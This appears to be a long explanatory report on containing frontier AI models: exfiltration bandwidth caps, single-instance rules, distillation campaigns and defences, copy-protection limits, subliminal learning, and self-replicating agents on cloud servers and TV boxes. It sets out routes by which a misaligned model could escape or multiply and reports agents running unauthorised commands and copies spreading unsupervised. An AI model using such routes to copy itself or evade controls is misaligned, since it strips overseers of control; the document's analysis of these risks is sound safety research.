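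The times in the table assume that a thief can use the whole cap. A thief limited to a tenth of it, because ordinary traffic takes the rest or to avoid attention, would need ten times as long. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would make the stolen copy less precise but cut 185 days to about 46. Each additional Weight Enclave that holds the model adds another outlet with its own cap. The cap therefore protects best when the model is very large, has few copies and produces little output. If the output is not much smaller than the weights, the standard calls for other controls.

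Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to be ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different companies. A laboratory with a few hundred agents could accept a cap that would be unworkable for a service with a billion users.

### Drives, and training at several sites

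Weight Enclaves in different buildings can't connect to each other directly. Transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive, with physical safeguards. The standard calls for two people to approve operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

Carrying the weights on a storage drive avoids the cap. Moving two terabytes by car in five hours transfers data at an average of about 0.9 gigabits per second, nearly 900 times the rate a one-megabit-per-second cap allows. The weights' security then depends on the drive's encryption and the people handling it. The transfer rule also doesn't require the sending site to delete its copy, so each delivery can add another usable copy.

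The ban on direct connections is a serious problem for training runs that need more chips than one building can hold. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, which usually change every weight, so an uncompressed update is about as large as the model. If a cap on outgoing data makes stealing the weights take 185 days, sending one uncompressed update would take about as long.

Some training methods need less communication. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes one called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains separately for perhaps 100 steps before sharing its results. If a step took ten seconds, the groups would need to share results about every 17 minutes, which is too often for drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging results by drive once a day, which at the same speed would mean 8,640 steps between exchanges. They call the idea speculative and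 leave open whether training across several sites is possible under their rules, and whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

### A guarded boundary or a single usable copy

A sealed site and a single-instance rule protect against different things:

| What happens | Sealed site | Single-instance rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| An operator starts a second copy inside the site | Allowed | Blocked |
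| An intruder sends the encrypted weights out over the network | Takes months or years if the cap is low | The file is useless without the key |
| A thief takes an encrypted drive | The drive's encryption has to hold | The file is useless without the key |
| Someone outside already has readable weights | No protection | No protection |
| A fire destroys one machine | Other copies survive | The only usable copy may be lost |

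Extra copies inside the site may not matter much, because the developer knows where they all are and can cut the power. The site can also keep backups. But the site's boundary doesn't help against misaligned copies working together inside it, and it gives no protection once a readable file of the weights has left.

A single-instance rule is meant to limit copies on both sides of the boundary, but it does so only if the attestation, the keys, the register and the step that disables the original all work. A bandwidth cap is much simpler, and engineers can test it by measuring how much data gets through.

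In addition to the boundary, the SL5 standard requires AI chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and can shut out the host computer without help from the CPU. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the CPU for this.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at such models, but they expect the defences against states to provide much of the protection needed. That is plausible for the bandwidth cap, which limits how fast either a spy or a model can send weights out.

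It is less convincing for key servers and registers, because a company's own AI agents may help run them. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 some of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers. An agent that could change a register's settings might approve an extra copy. An agent that could get its own code signed might run it inside a Weight Enclave, but the hardware cap would still limit how fast the weights could leave.

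### What developers reported by late 2026

Anthropic rates its current protections ASL-3 on its own scale. They are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company. In its May 2025 report on these protections, Anthropic described "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, but did not give a rate. The company hoped to lower the limits until it would be very hard for an intruder to take the weights before someone noticed, and saw the limits as preparation for isolated networks.

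Isolated networks have proved harder. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, records a plan to build a small prototype and measure how much it would slow the company's work. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

By October Anthropic was more optimistic, reporting in its updated safety roadmap that it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap still describes the company's protections as ASL-3.

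Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goal of each level in RAND's scale, but not the specific measures. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends its own level, "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL2. The framework notes that these measures also protect against a model that tries to copy itself out. It does not state which level Google has reached.

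Both companies argue that the higher levels depend on what others do. Google thinks its recommendations will work only if all leading developers follow them. In a February post about its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's assessment of SL5. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the industry recommendations name SL4. Neither company claims to have reached SL5.

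## Copying a model's behaviour through its outputs

A sealed data centre still has to send out the model's answers, and another developer can use those answers to train a model of its own. This is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. In a related method, behavioural cloning, a model learns to imitate recorded actions, such as the commands an AI agent gave while repairing a program.

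Neither method needs the teacher's weights, because the student learns from the text the teacher is meant to produce. Encrypting the weights, tying them to one chip or limiting the number of instances therefore does not prevent either method.

### Learning from another model's answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term "distillation" in 2015. They wanted to pack what a large model had learned into a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Their student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Training makes this total, the loss, as small as possible:

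L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that the teacher gives to the first possible answer, q₁ is the student's probability for the same answer, and so on. Suppose a teacher and two students have to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". (The numbers are invented.)

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
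| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss | 0.80 if a student matches exactly | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Student B gives the right answer the same probability as the teacher, but its loss is still above the minimum because it reverses the probabilities of Sydney and Melbourne. The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are also useful, because they show which mistakes are more plausible. To give them more influence, Hinton and his co-authors flattened the probabilities during training. One setting turns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

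The word "distillation" has since acquired a looser meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as a use of synthetic data, in which a developer collects text from a stronger model, usually over the internet, and trains its own model to predict that text. The student is then trained only on the words the teacher produced, not on the full list of probabilities. This matters less over many answers, because a teacher that samples words according to its probabilities will write "Sydney" about as often as those probabilities imply.

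Behavioural cloning is less reliable on long tasks. If a student chooses the same action as its teacher 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will match the teacher for 100 steps in only about 37% of runs. A departure can also lead to a situation that none of the recordings cover. With language models the two methods overlap, since an agent's actions are mostly text, and a student that learns from an agent's commands is using both.

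### Campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell it.

A second report followed in September, covering seven Chinese companies, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). By far the largest campaign in these reports ran from May to July, and Anthropic attributed it to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day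 and used more than 3,500 accounts.

| Accused party | Anthropic's account | Exchanges | What the campaign collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and use of tools |
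| Alibaba-affiliated operators | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone with continuing access can keep up with new versions in this way, which a stolen file of weights would not allow.

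Some of the data came from people who didn't know they were involved. The Hacker News reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed Claude conversations between their own models and users, some containing sensitive information from individuals and large companies. Other transcripts came from resellers who had saved their customers' conversations without telling them. Most of the cases involved Claude's less powerful models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that used its strongest model classes, Fable or Mythos.

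All these figures and attributions come from Anthropic. It based the attributions in the February account on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services. Anthropic already supported US export controls on chips and presents the campaigns as an argument for them, so it has a reason to stress the campaigns' importance. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* treats distillation as less important. It reports that one lab tried buying training data from Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor, and it describes distillation as a shortcut to useful data for certain skills, "nothing more, nothing less". The number of exchanges doesn't settle how important distillation is, because it shows how much text a company collected and not how much its models improved.

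If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of output, at four bytes a token, the text would total about 600 gigabytes, or five times the size of Qwen3.5-122B's weights. Sending that much text would take 56 days under the one-megabit cap from the previous section's example, and that cap would be unworkable for a public service.

### How close students come, and at what cost

In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of how much a student model learns from different kinds of output. The tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许超 (Xu Chao) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%.

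Training on the full reasoning instead of summaries led to 43 more solved problems. The article doesn't give Opus 4.8's own score or the students' scores before training, so we can't tell from these numbers how much distillation narrowed the gap between the students and Opus 4.8. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports a similar result from OpenAI in coding and defensive security work, where students given the exact reasoning did better than students given summaries.

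A benchmark in one field also measures only part of how similar a student model is to its teacher. A student trained on programming examples may match its teacher at programming but do much worse than the teacher in medicine or law. Similarly, the successor in Hintze's experiment acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

Anthropic says distillation costs a fraction of what it would take to develop the same abilities independently, but gives no figure. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the 151 billion tokens in the example above would cost roughly $3.8 million, compared with more than $100 million to train a leading model. This estimate excludes the cost of sending the questions, the computing power for training the student, and the student itself, which has to be a capable model before distillation starts. Anthropic notes that distillation on this scale requires advanced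 chips.

### Defences and their price

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Some of the methods concern the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. Customers who connect their own software to Claude receive this reasoning only in encrypted form, but distillers had found ways to obtain the text.

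One of the new methods, "preserved thinking", ties each encrypted record to the conversation that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a record, or a linked account, can use it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the protection covers every customer account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse in new accounts.

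Anthropic credits the reduction to the combination of its methods, not to preserved thinking alone. Xu describes two other methods. Automatic filters block attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and must pay for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

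The 99% figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, not to how good the resulting students are. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this number had fallen to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers, and the student that learned from summaries solved 359 of 500 problems. The remaining extraction could also be substantial, since one per cent of a campaign as large as the Alibaba one would be about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times the size of the DeepSeek campaign.

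OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes several layers of protection, from how the company trains its models to how it investigates coordinated campaigns. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held outside the test, a distiller who wanted 100,000 pieces of reasoning would need about 185,000 attempts against the older model and 50 million against the newer one. The extra attempts would cost money and make the campaign easier to notice.

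These defences have drawbacks for honest customers. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block 10,000 out of every 10 million legitimate requests. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise their agents, since it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. This objection has some force where models may be misaligned, because hiding the reasoning from distillers also hides it from people who might have caught an agent misbehaving. The developer can still read the reasoning but isn't watching each customer's systems.

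The other cost is lost sales. Distillers are paying customers, and according to Xu, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing to sell them trillions of tokens. Anthropic points out that a company that does nothing about distillation saves money on defences and keeps the income. It wants other developers to adopt similar protections, because distillers who can't use Claude can move to a less protected model.

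### A limit that uncopyable programs share

Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any form of copy protection could rule it out. It comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's work on a much stronger kind of protection than an enclave. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011), a paper that dates from 2009, Aaronson asks whether a quantum state could serve as a program that a buyer can run on any input, as often as needed, but cannot use to make further working programs.

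Even this protection fails if someone can learn the program's function from its inputs and outputs. The argument has three steps:

1. The buyer runs the protected program on many inputs and records the outputs. Each run disturbs the quantum state by only a tiny amount, so the program keeps working.
2. The buyer uses these records to learn an ordinary program that does the same job.
3. The ordinary program is plain data, and the buyer can copy it without limit.

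The quantum state itself is never copied, so the law of physics that protects it is no help.

Aaronson's formal version allows for imperfect learning. Suppose a learner can efficiently produce a program that gives the right output with probability 1 − δ on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. Then no scheme can hold pirated copies to a meaningfully lower success rate on those inputs. With δ = 0.05, for example, a pirate can make any number of copies that are right about 95% of the time. ("Efficiently" means that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.)

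Whether this applies to a large language model is partly an empirical question. Nobody has proved that an outsider could efficiently learn everything such a model does, and distillation experiments don't show it. But the answer also depends on the distribution of inputs. A student model that does well on ordinary programming problems is a useful pirated copy for a programmer, even if it differs from its teacher on prompts that programmers never write.

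The result is also a reason to keep a model on the developer's own servers. A buyer who owns a quantum program can run it a billion times in private. A company that hosts its model charges for each query, and it can watch for suspicious patterns and close a customer's account. Ordinary weights behind a well-monitored service may therefore be safer from distillation than uncopyable weights in a customer's hands.

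Learnable functions are the clearest case where copy protection fails, but not the only one. Aaronson showed that every function that can't be learned from its outputs could be protected, but the proof assumes an idealised device that everyone can use and nobody can look inside. The proof also rules out only pirates who more than double the number of programs, whereas a single-instance rule has to stop one program from becoming two. Aaronson notes that a buyer with a very reliable quantum program may be able to split it into two slightly less reliable ones and give one to a friend.

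Later, *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions can't be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their outputs. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) concludes from this that no universal scheme can exist. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) extends the impossibility result to protected programs that are only approximately correct, a description that fits neural networks more naturally.

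Copy protection remains possible for particular functions, but progress is slow. According to *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), researchers still have no scheme that is provably secure without idealised assumptions for point functions, which only recognise one secret password. For a broad class of other functions, they have schemes that work when each suspected copy is tested on its own question, but not when all the copies are tested on the same one. Language models are very different from both kinds of function.

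### Preferences passed on through numbers

A student can apparently also pick up traits that its training data don't mention. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in a similar way.

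The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same weights, which suggests a cause. The same weights affect many outputs, so a change that makes one kind of output more likely also shifts others. When the student has the teacher's starting weights, imitating the teacher's numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's moved, so the student also picks up the unrelated preference. Imitating the same numbers has different side effects in a network with different starting weights.

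Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the small share of tokens at which the teacher and the student would have produced different outputs. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect even more fragile. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. In most of their experiments, they trained students on 10,000 number sequences and then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The students picked up the preference only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and the best size depended on the preferred animal. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect vanished.

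It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The table shows how often a student mentioned wolves in its answers after learning from a wolf-loving teacher, with one size of add-on. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

| System prompt during training | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with none | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
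| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student was the same Qwen model throughout. The preference could be overwhelming with matching prompts that named a model, but it mostly faded with a different prompt. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an "unstable channel" for passing on behaviour, though they worry that someone could deliberately hide signals in training data.

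A rival company's student model is therefore unlikely to show the effect, because it usually starts from different weights and its developer may well train all of them. A company that trains its next model on text from its current one, starting from the same weights, comes closer to the conditions in which the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues tested mostly harmless preferences in models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out a more robust effect in larger models. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose that service's methods, so nobody outside the company can check whether the LoRA explanation covers those cases.

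### Whether a student is a replica

Even if a misaligned model can't copy its weights, someone could distil it by training a student model on its outputs. Whether the student counts as a replica depends on which of the original model's abilities, dispositions and goals it inherits, and it may inherit some without the others.

Abilities transfer best. The evidence from programming tests is strong, and the companies accused by Anthropic evidently thought the results worth millions of queries.

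A student model learns the teacher's tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user, when its training examples display them, but a distiller can choose examples that don't. Anthropic's main complaint is that student models acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards, which implies that much of Claude's character does not transfer. A distiller can even use the teacher's outputs to give the student a tendency the teacher lacks. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek collected inoffensive answers about dissidents and party leaders to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

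It is hardest to assess whether a student model would copy its teacher's goals. A misaligned teacher that behaves well whenever it might be observed produces mostly ordinary, helpful text. A student that imitates this text learns to be helpful, and there is no particular reason to expect it to acquire the hidden goal. If the teacher pursued its goal openly, the student could learn that too, but people reading the outputs could notice. Subliminal learning might transfer a goal without anyone noticing, but the experiments published so far show changes in preferences and behaviour, which are weaker than a goal that a model would pursue by new means in unfamiliar situations.

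| | Copied weights | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | The same | Often close in the areas the examples cover |
| Dispositions | The same | Those the examples display, and occasionally others |
| Goals | The same | Unknown |
| Time needed | 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests | In the largest known campaign, about three months of collecting data, plus training |
| Keeps running if the original is switched off | Yes | Yes |
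| Would a working single-instance rule prevent it? | Yes | No |

A student model keeps running without its teacher but usually can't do everything the teacher can, so it would not count as a replica under the Fudan team's definition. It would also do little to preserve the original model. If Alibaba trained later versions of Qwen on Claude's answers, those versions would be different models with some of Claude's skills.

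A model that needed only helpers could make them by distillation, but this would require a suitable starting model, a great deal of computing power and weeks or months without interference. Downloading an open-weight model takes an afternoon at most, so distillation is worth the extra effort only for abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

Regulators could in principle extend a single-instance rule to student models, but the line would be hard to draw. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and a rule that counted each of these as a copy would forbid the practice. A threshold based on the amount of training text that came from other models would have to allow for some, because AI-written text is all over the internet and almost any new model has learned a little from older ones.

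Distillation inside a company may matter more for misalignment than the campaigns by outsiders. When a developer trains a model's successor on that model's outputs, nobody has to steal anything or evade a filter, and the weights stay where they are. The developer also has good reasons to start from similar weights and to use a large amount of the older model's text. A register of instances would record the successor as a new model with its own approved copies. The developer would have to test the successor's behaviour to find out whether it had inherited something unwanted, because the experiments with number sequences suggest that reading the training data might not be enough.

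## Agents that spread without copying protected weights

Distillation takes months and a lot of computing power, but an agent can multiply within minutes if it copies only its own settings and keeps using a model that someone else runs. A single-instance rule doesn't prevent this, nor does it stop an agent from spreading with weights that are already public.

### Fifty kilobytes of text

*personality self replicators*, a LessWrong post by eggsyntax from March 2026, described the first case, using OpenClaw as its example. OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model work as an agent for long periods. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that set out its character and aims. Anyone can download the rest of the program. The language model usually stays on its developer's servers, and the agent contacts it over the internet.

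To replicate, such an agent has to copy its text files to another server and start the program there. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 2.4 million times as large as those files. The files could leave in less than half a second even under the illustrative one-megabit cap from the section on sealed data centres.

In the post's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a cloud server, and it uses her account to do so while she sleeps. The danger comes from copies that nobody supervises any more. Someone might tell an agent to spread, or an ordinary prompt might accidentally cause it to.

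The copies can also change. Those that spread best will become more common, and an agent can deliberately rewrite its own files to spread better. According to eggsyntax, these agents differ in this way from computer viruses, which spread easily but don't adapt. One commenter expected that once a few such agents could survive somewhere, others would quickly fill all the available space.

Even so, the post predicts that these agents would do roughly the kind of damage that computer viruses do, through scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. It does not treat them as a likely threat to humanity's survival. Computer viruses can be very hard to eliminate, though. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and arrested people to stop the Emotet virus, and within a year it was spreading again.

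In the comments, eggsyntax guessed that the chance of serious harm in 2026 was below 20%, excluding scams that people start themselves. Another commenter guessed that there was a 50% chance such agents would appear at all by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's RepliBench had already considered these agents under the label "API only", meaning that they reach their model only through the provider's interface. But a former member of the institute commented that most of its analysis of this case had stayed internal.

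A register of instances would not detect this spread, because the number of usable copies of the weights would stay the same. In the earlier invented example, one instance could handle 200 conversations at once, so a single approved instance could serve 200 of these agents, and 5,000 instances could serve a million.

### Expensive, passive and badly named

Several commenters doubted that the agents of early 2026 could spread this way. One, who was using an OpenClaw agent for research, pointed out that it needed one of the best models to be effective, and that those are expensive. An agent that used two million tokens a day at $25 per million would need $50 a day, and a hundred copies would need $5,000. Agents have tried to earn money in various ways, but the post concedes that many of these attempts fail.

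The same commenter found the agent too passive, as it kept asking for permission. The commenter thought that even someone trying to build a self-perpetuating agent would fail, because the underlying model was not inclined to cooperate. This is one person's experience with one agent, and it is less reassuring after the incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents ran commands on the company's research computers.

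Another commenter noted that websites already have ways to keep bots from opening accounts, and that agents often got stuck at that step. Failed attempts would also give people time to study the problem before it became widespread.

One commenter preferred to call these agents "scaffolded systems", because a model's character usually comes from its weights as well as its prompt. eggsyntax replied that this term would include the weights, when the point is that these agents can spread without anyone copying them. Another commenter observed that Claude plays a fairly limited range of characters whatever the prompt. An agent that moved its text files from Claude to a different model might therefore behave quite differently.

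### The provider can refuse service

These agents stop working if they lose access to a model, which is a serious weakness. The Fudan researchers made the same point about agents built on o1. Hosting companies can also shut down an agent's server, and payment companies can cut off its money, but the agent can find other servers and may use cryptocurrency. In March 2026, only a few companies had models good enough for long tasks, so eggsyntax considered those companies a very powerful place to intervene.

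A provider first has to notice the agent. The post's author estimated that providers together handled tens of trillions of tokens a day, and expected successful agents to blend in with ordinary traffic. Anthropic's experience with distillers is mixed evidence on whether providers would notice. The company closed tens of thousands of accounts, but the largest campaign still ran for about three months.

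A single-instance rule would help here indirectly. As long as the only usable copies of a model are on its developer's machines, every agent that depends on the model has to go through the developer. If the weights leaked, an agent could use a copy that nobody would switch off.

Open-weight models also weaken this control. The commenter with the research agent predicted that they would match the best models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, within six to nine months, which looks about right. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

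A company that hosts an open-weight model can refuse to serve an agent, but other companies can host the same weights. The volume of traffic also makes such an agent hard to detect. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of these hosting companies, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The agent in the cost example would account for one token in 20 million. An agent with enough hardware could also run the model itself, without a provider.

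### A language model on fifteen TV boxes

In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers tested small open-weight models on cheap consumer devices to find out how much hardware an agent would need to self-replicate (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). Unlike an OpenClaw agent, such a replicator would carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site.

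The results below also draw on Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese.

| Question | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small model set up another model on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama 3.1-8B on nine types of hardware | It succeeded on eight |
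| Can cheap devices run a useful model together? | The researchers split a version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each | It ran at 0.39 tokens per second |
| Can a model spread through a network? | GLM-5.2 tried to install a model with 8 billion parameters on eight simulated Android devices | It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other |
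| Do small models learn from earlier attempts? | Models left notes for later copies | Success at setting up a model rose from 45% to as high as 84% |

The first result is the most relevant to ordinary malware. A conventional worm works only on the kinds of device its author planned for. Software for running AI models is known to be hard to get working on different hardware, but the small model managed it on devices as different as a Mac and a hobbyist's circuit board.

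Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the tests that completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman write that stronger models can also complete it.

The TV boxes showed that such hardware is barely adequate. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each held a part of it. At 0.39 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes almost 13 minutes.

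Such a replicator would therefore spread slowly. Each copy would take a day or more, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If the number doubled every three days, a replicator that started on one device would need about nine weeks to reach two million, roughly the size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. Palisade's agents needed less than an hour per copy, but they had GPUs.

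According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers calculated that a network as large as Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the model, each using 15 boxes. All the copies together would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, or five ordinary AI servers. A rule that counts copies would treat those 133,000 as far more serious than a few dozen copies of a frontier model in a data centre, although the few dozen could probably do more harm.

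The replicator would have to send large files between devices that normally have no reason to contact each other. Stanciuc notes that internet providers could detect this traffic and isolate the affected customers. But the replicator's network would have no central server to shut down, and the owner of a TV box may never notice that it is being used.

### "Engineered to succeed"

The study drew criticism within a day. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, wrote that the researchers had "engineered" the experiment "to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines did not require a login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv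 and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

The missing login is the most serious of these objections, and the researchers concede it and describe the network result as an upper bound on real-world success. As in Palisade's experiment, the instruction to spread matters less, because both studies measured ability rather than inclination.

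Another limitation is that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it, and installed a much weaker model. Switching off that server would have ended the spread unless one of the small models could take over, and in these tests small models could not complete the chain. The Fudan team would not have counted this as self-replication. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the GLM-5.2 researchers acknowledging, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

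The warning therefore depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman, who expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They think small replicators would be possible soon after, but call this a rough estimate. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a test in which a small model completed the chain. Even if one does so by January, it will have matched GLM-5.2 only on a simplified test with unlocked devices, which would not show that it could spread across the internet.

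Saxton ran a smaller test at home eight days after the study appeared. He put a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a cheap single-board computer and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's trial of a model about a ninth the size of Qwen3.5-9B, so it is weak evidence about the forecast. It does illustrate that a model can run on a cheap device and still be far from doing anything reliably there.

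### Nothing on a TV box would enforce the rule

A single-instance rule cannot cover open-weight models that have already been released, such as Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GLM. Unencrypted copies of their weights are on an unknown number of computers. A developer could issue a new, encrypted version, but the old files would keep working. Removing a model from a public download site would not affect existing copies either.

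The devices would not help either, because a TV box has no attestation and does not check a register before running a program. Older AI chips cause the same problem for Gomes's proposal, but he could at least expect them to wear out. To close this gap, manufacturers would have to put safeguards in televisions, phones and ovens as well as AI chips, and owners would have to replace their existing devices.

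Size offers some protection for the strongest models. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, five trillion weights would take up 2.5 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 600 TV boxes. For now, a stolen frontier model would need data-centre hardware to run at a useful speed. Attestation is most practical on that hardware, so a rule for frontier models would be useful even if it didn't cover household devices.

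### How long closed models stay ahead

The best argument for the rule is therefore that it could still protect the strongest models, whose developers have never released the weights. The value of this protection depends on how soon anyone can download an equally good model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score and counting how many days earlier a closed model had reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, does something similar for the research organisation Epoch AI, using an index of cybersecurity skills. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate from Mozilla.

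| Source | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Chinese models | About 4 months |

The cybersecurity lag is the longest, and it is the most relevant to replication because an agent usually has to break into a machine before it can copy anything there. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief* in October, which means the best open-weight model then was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April.

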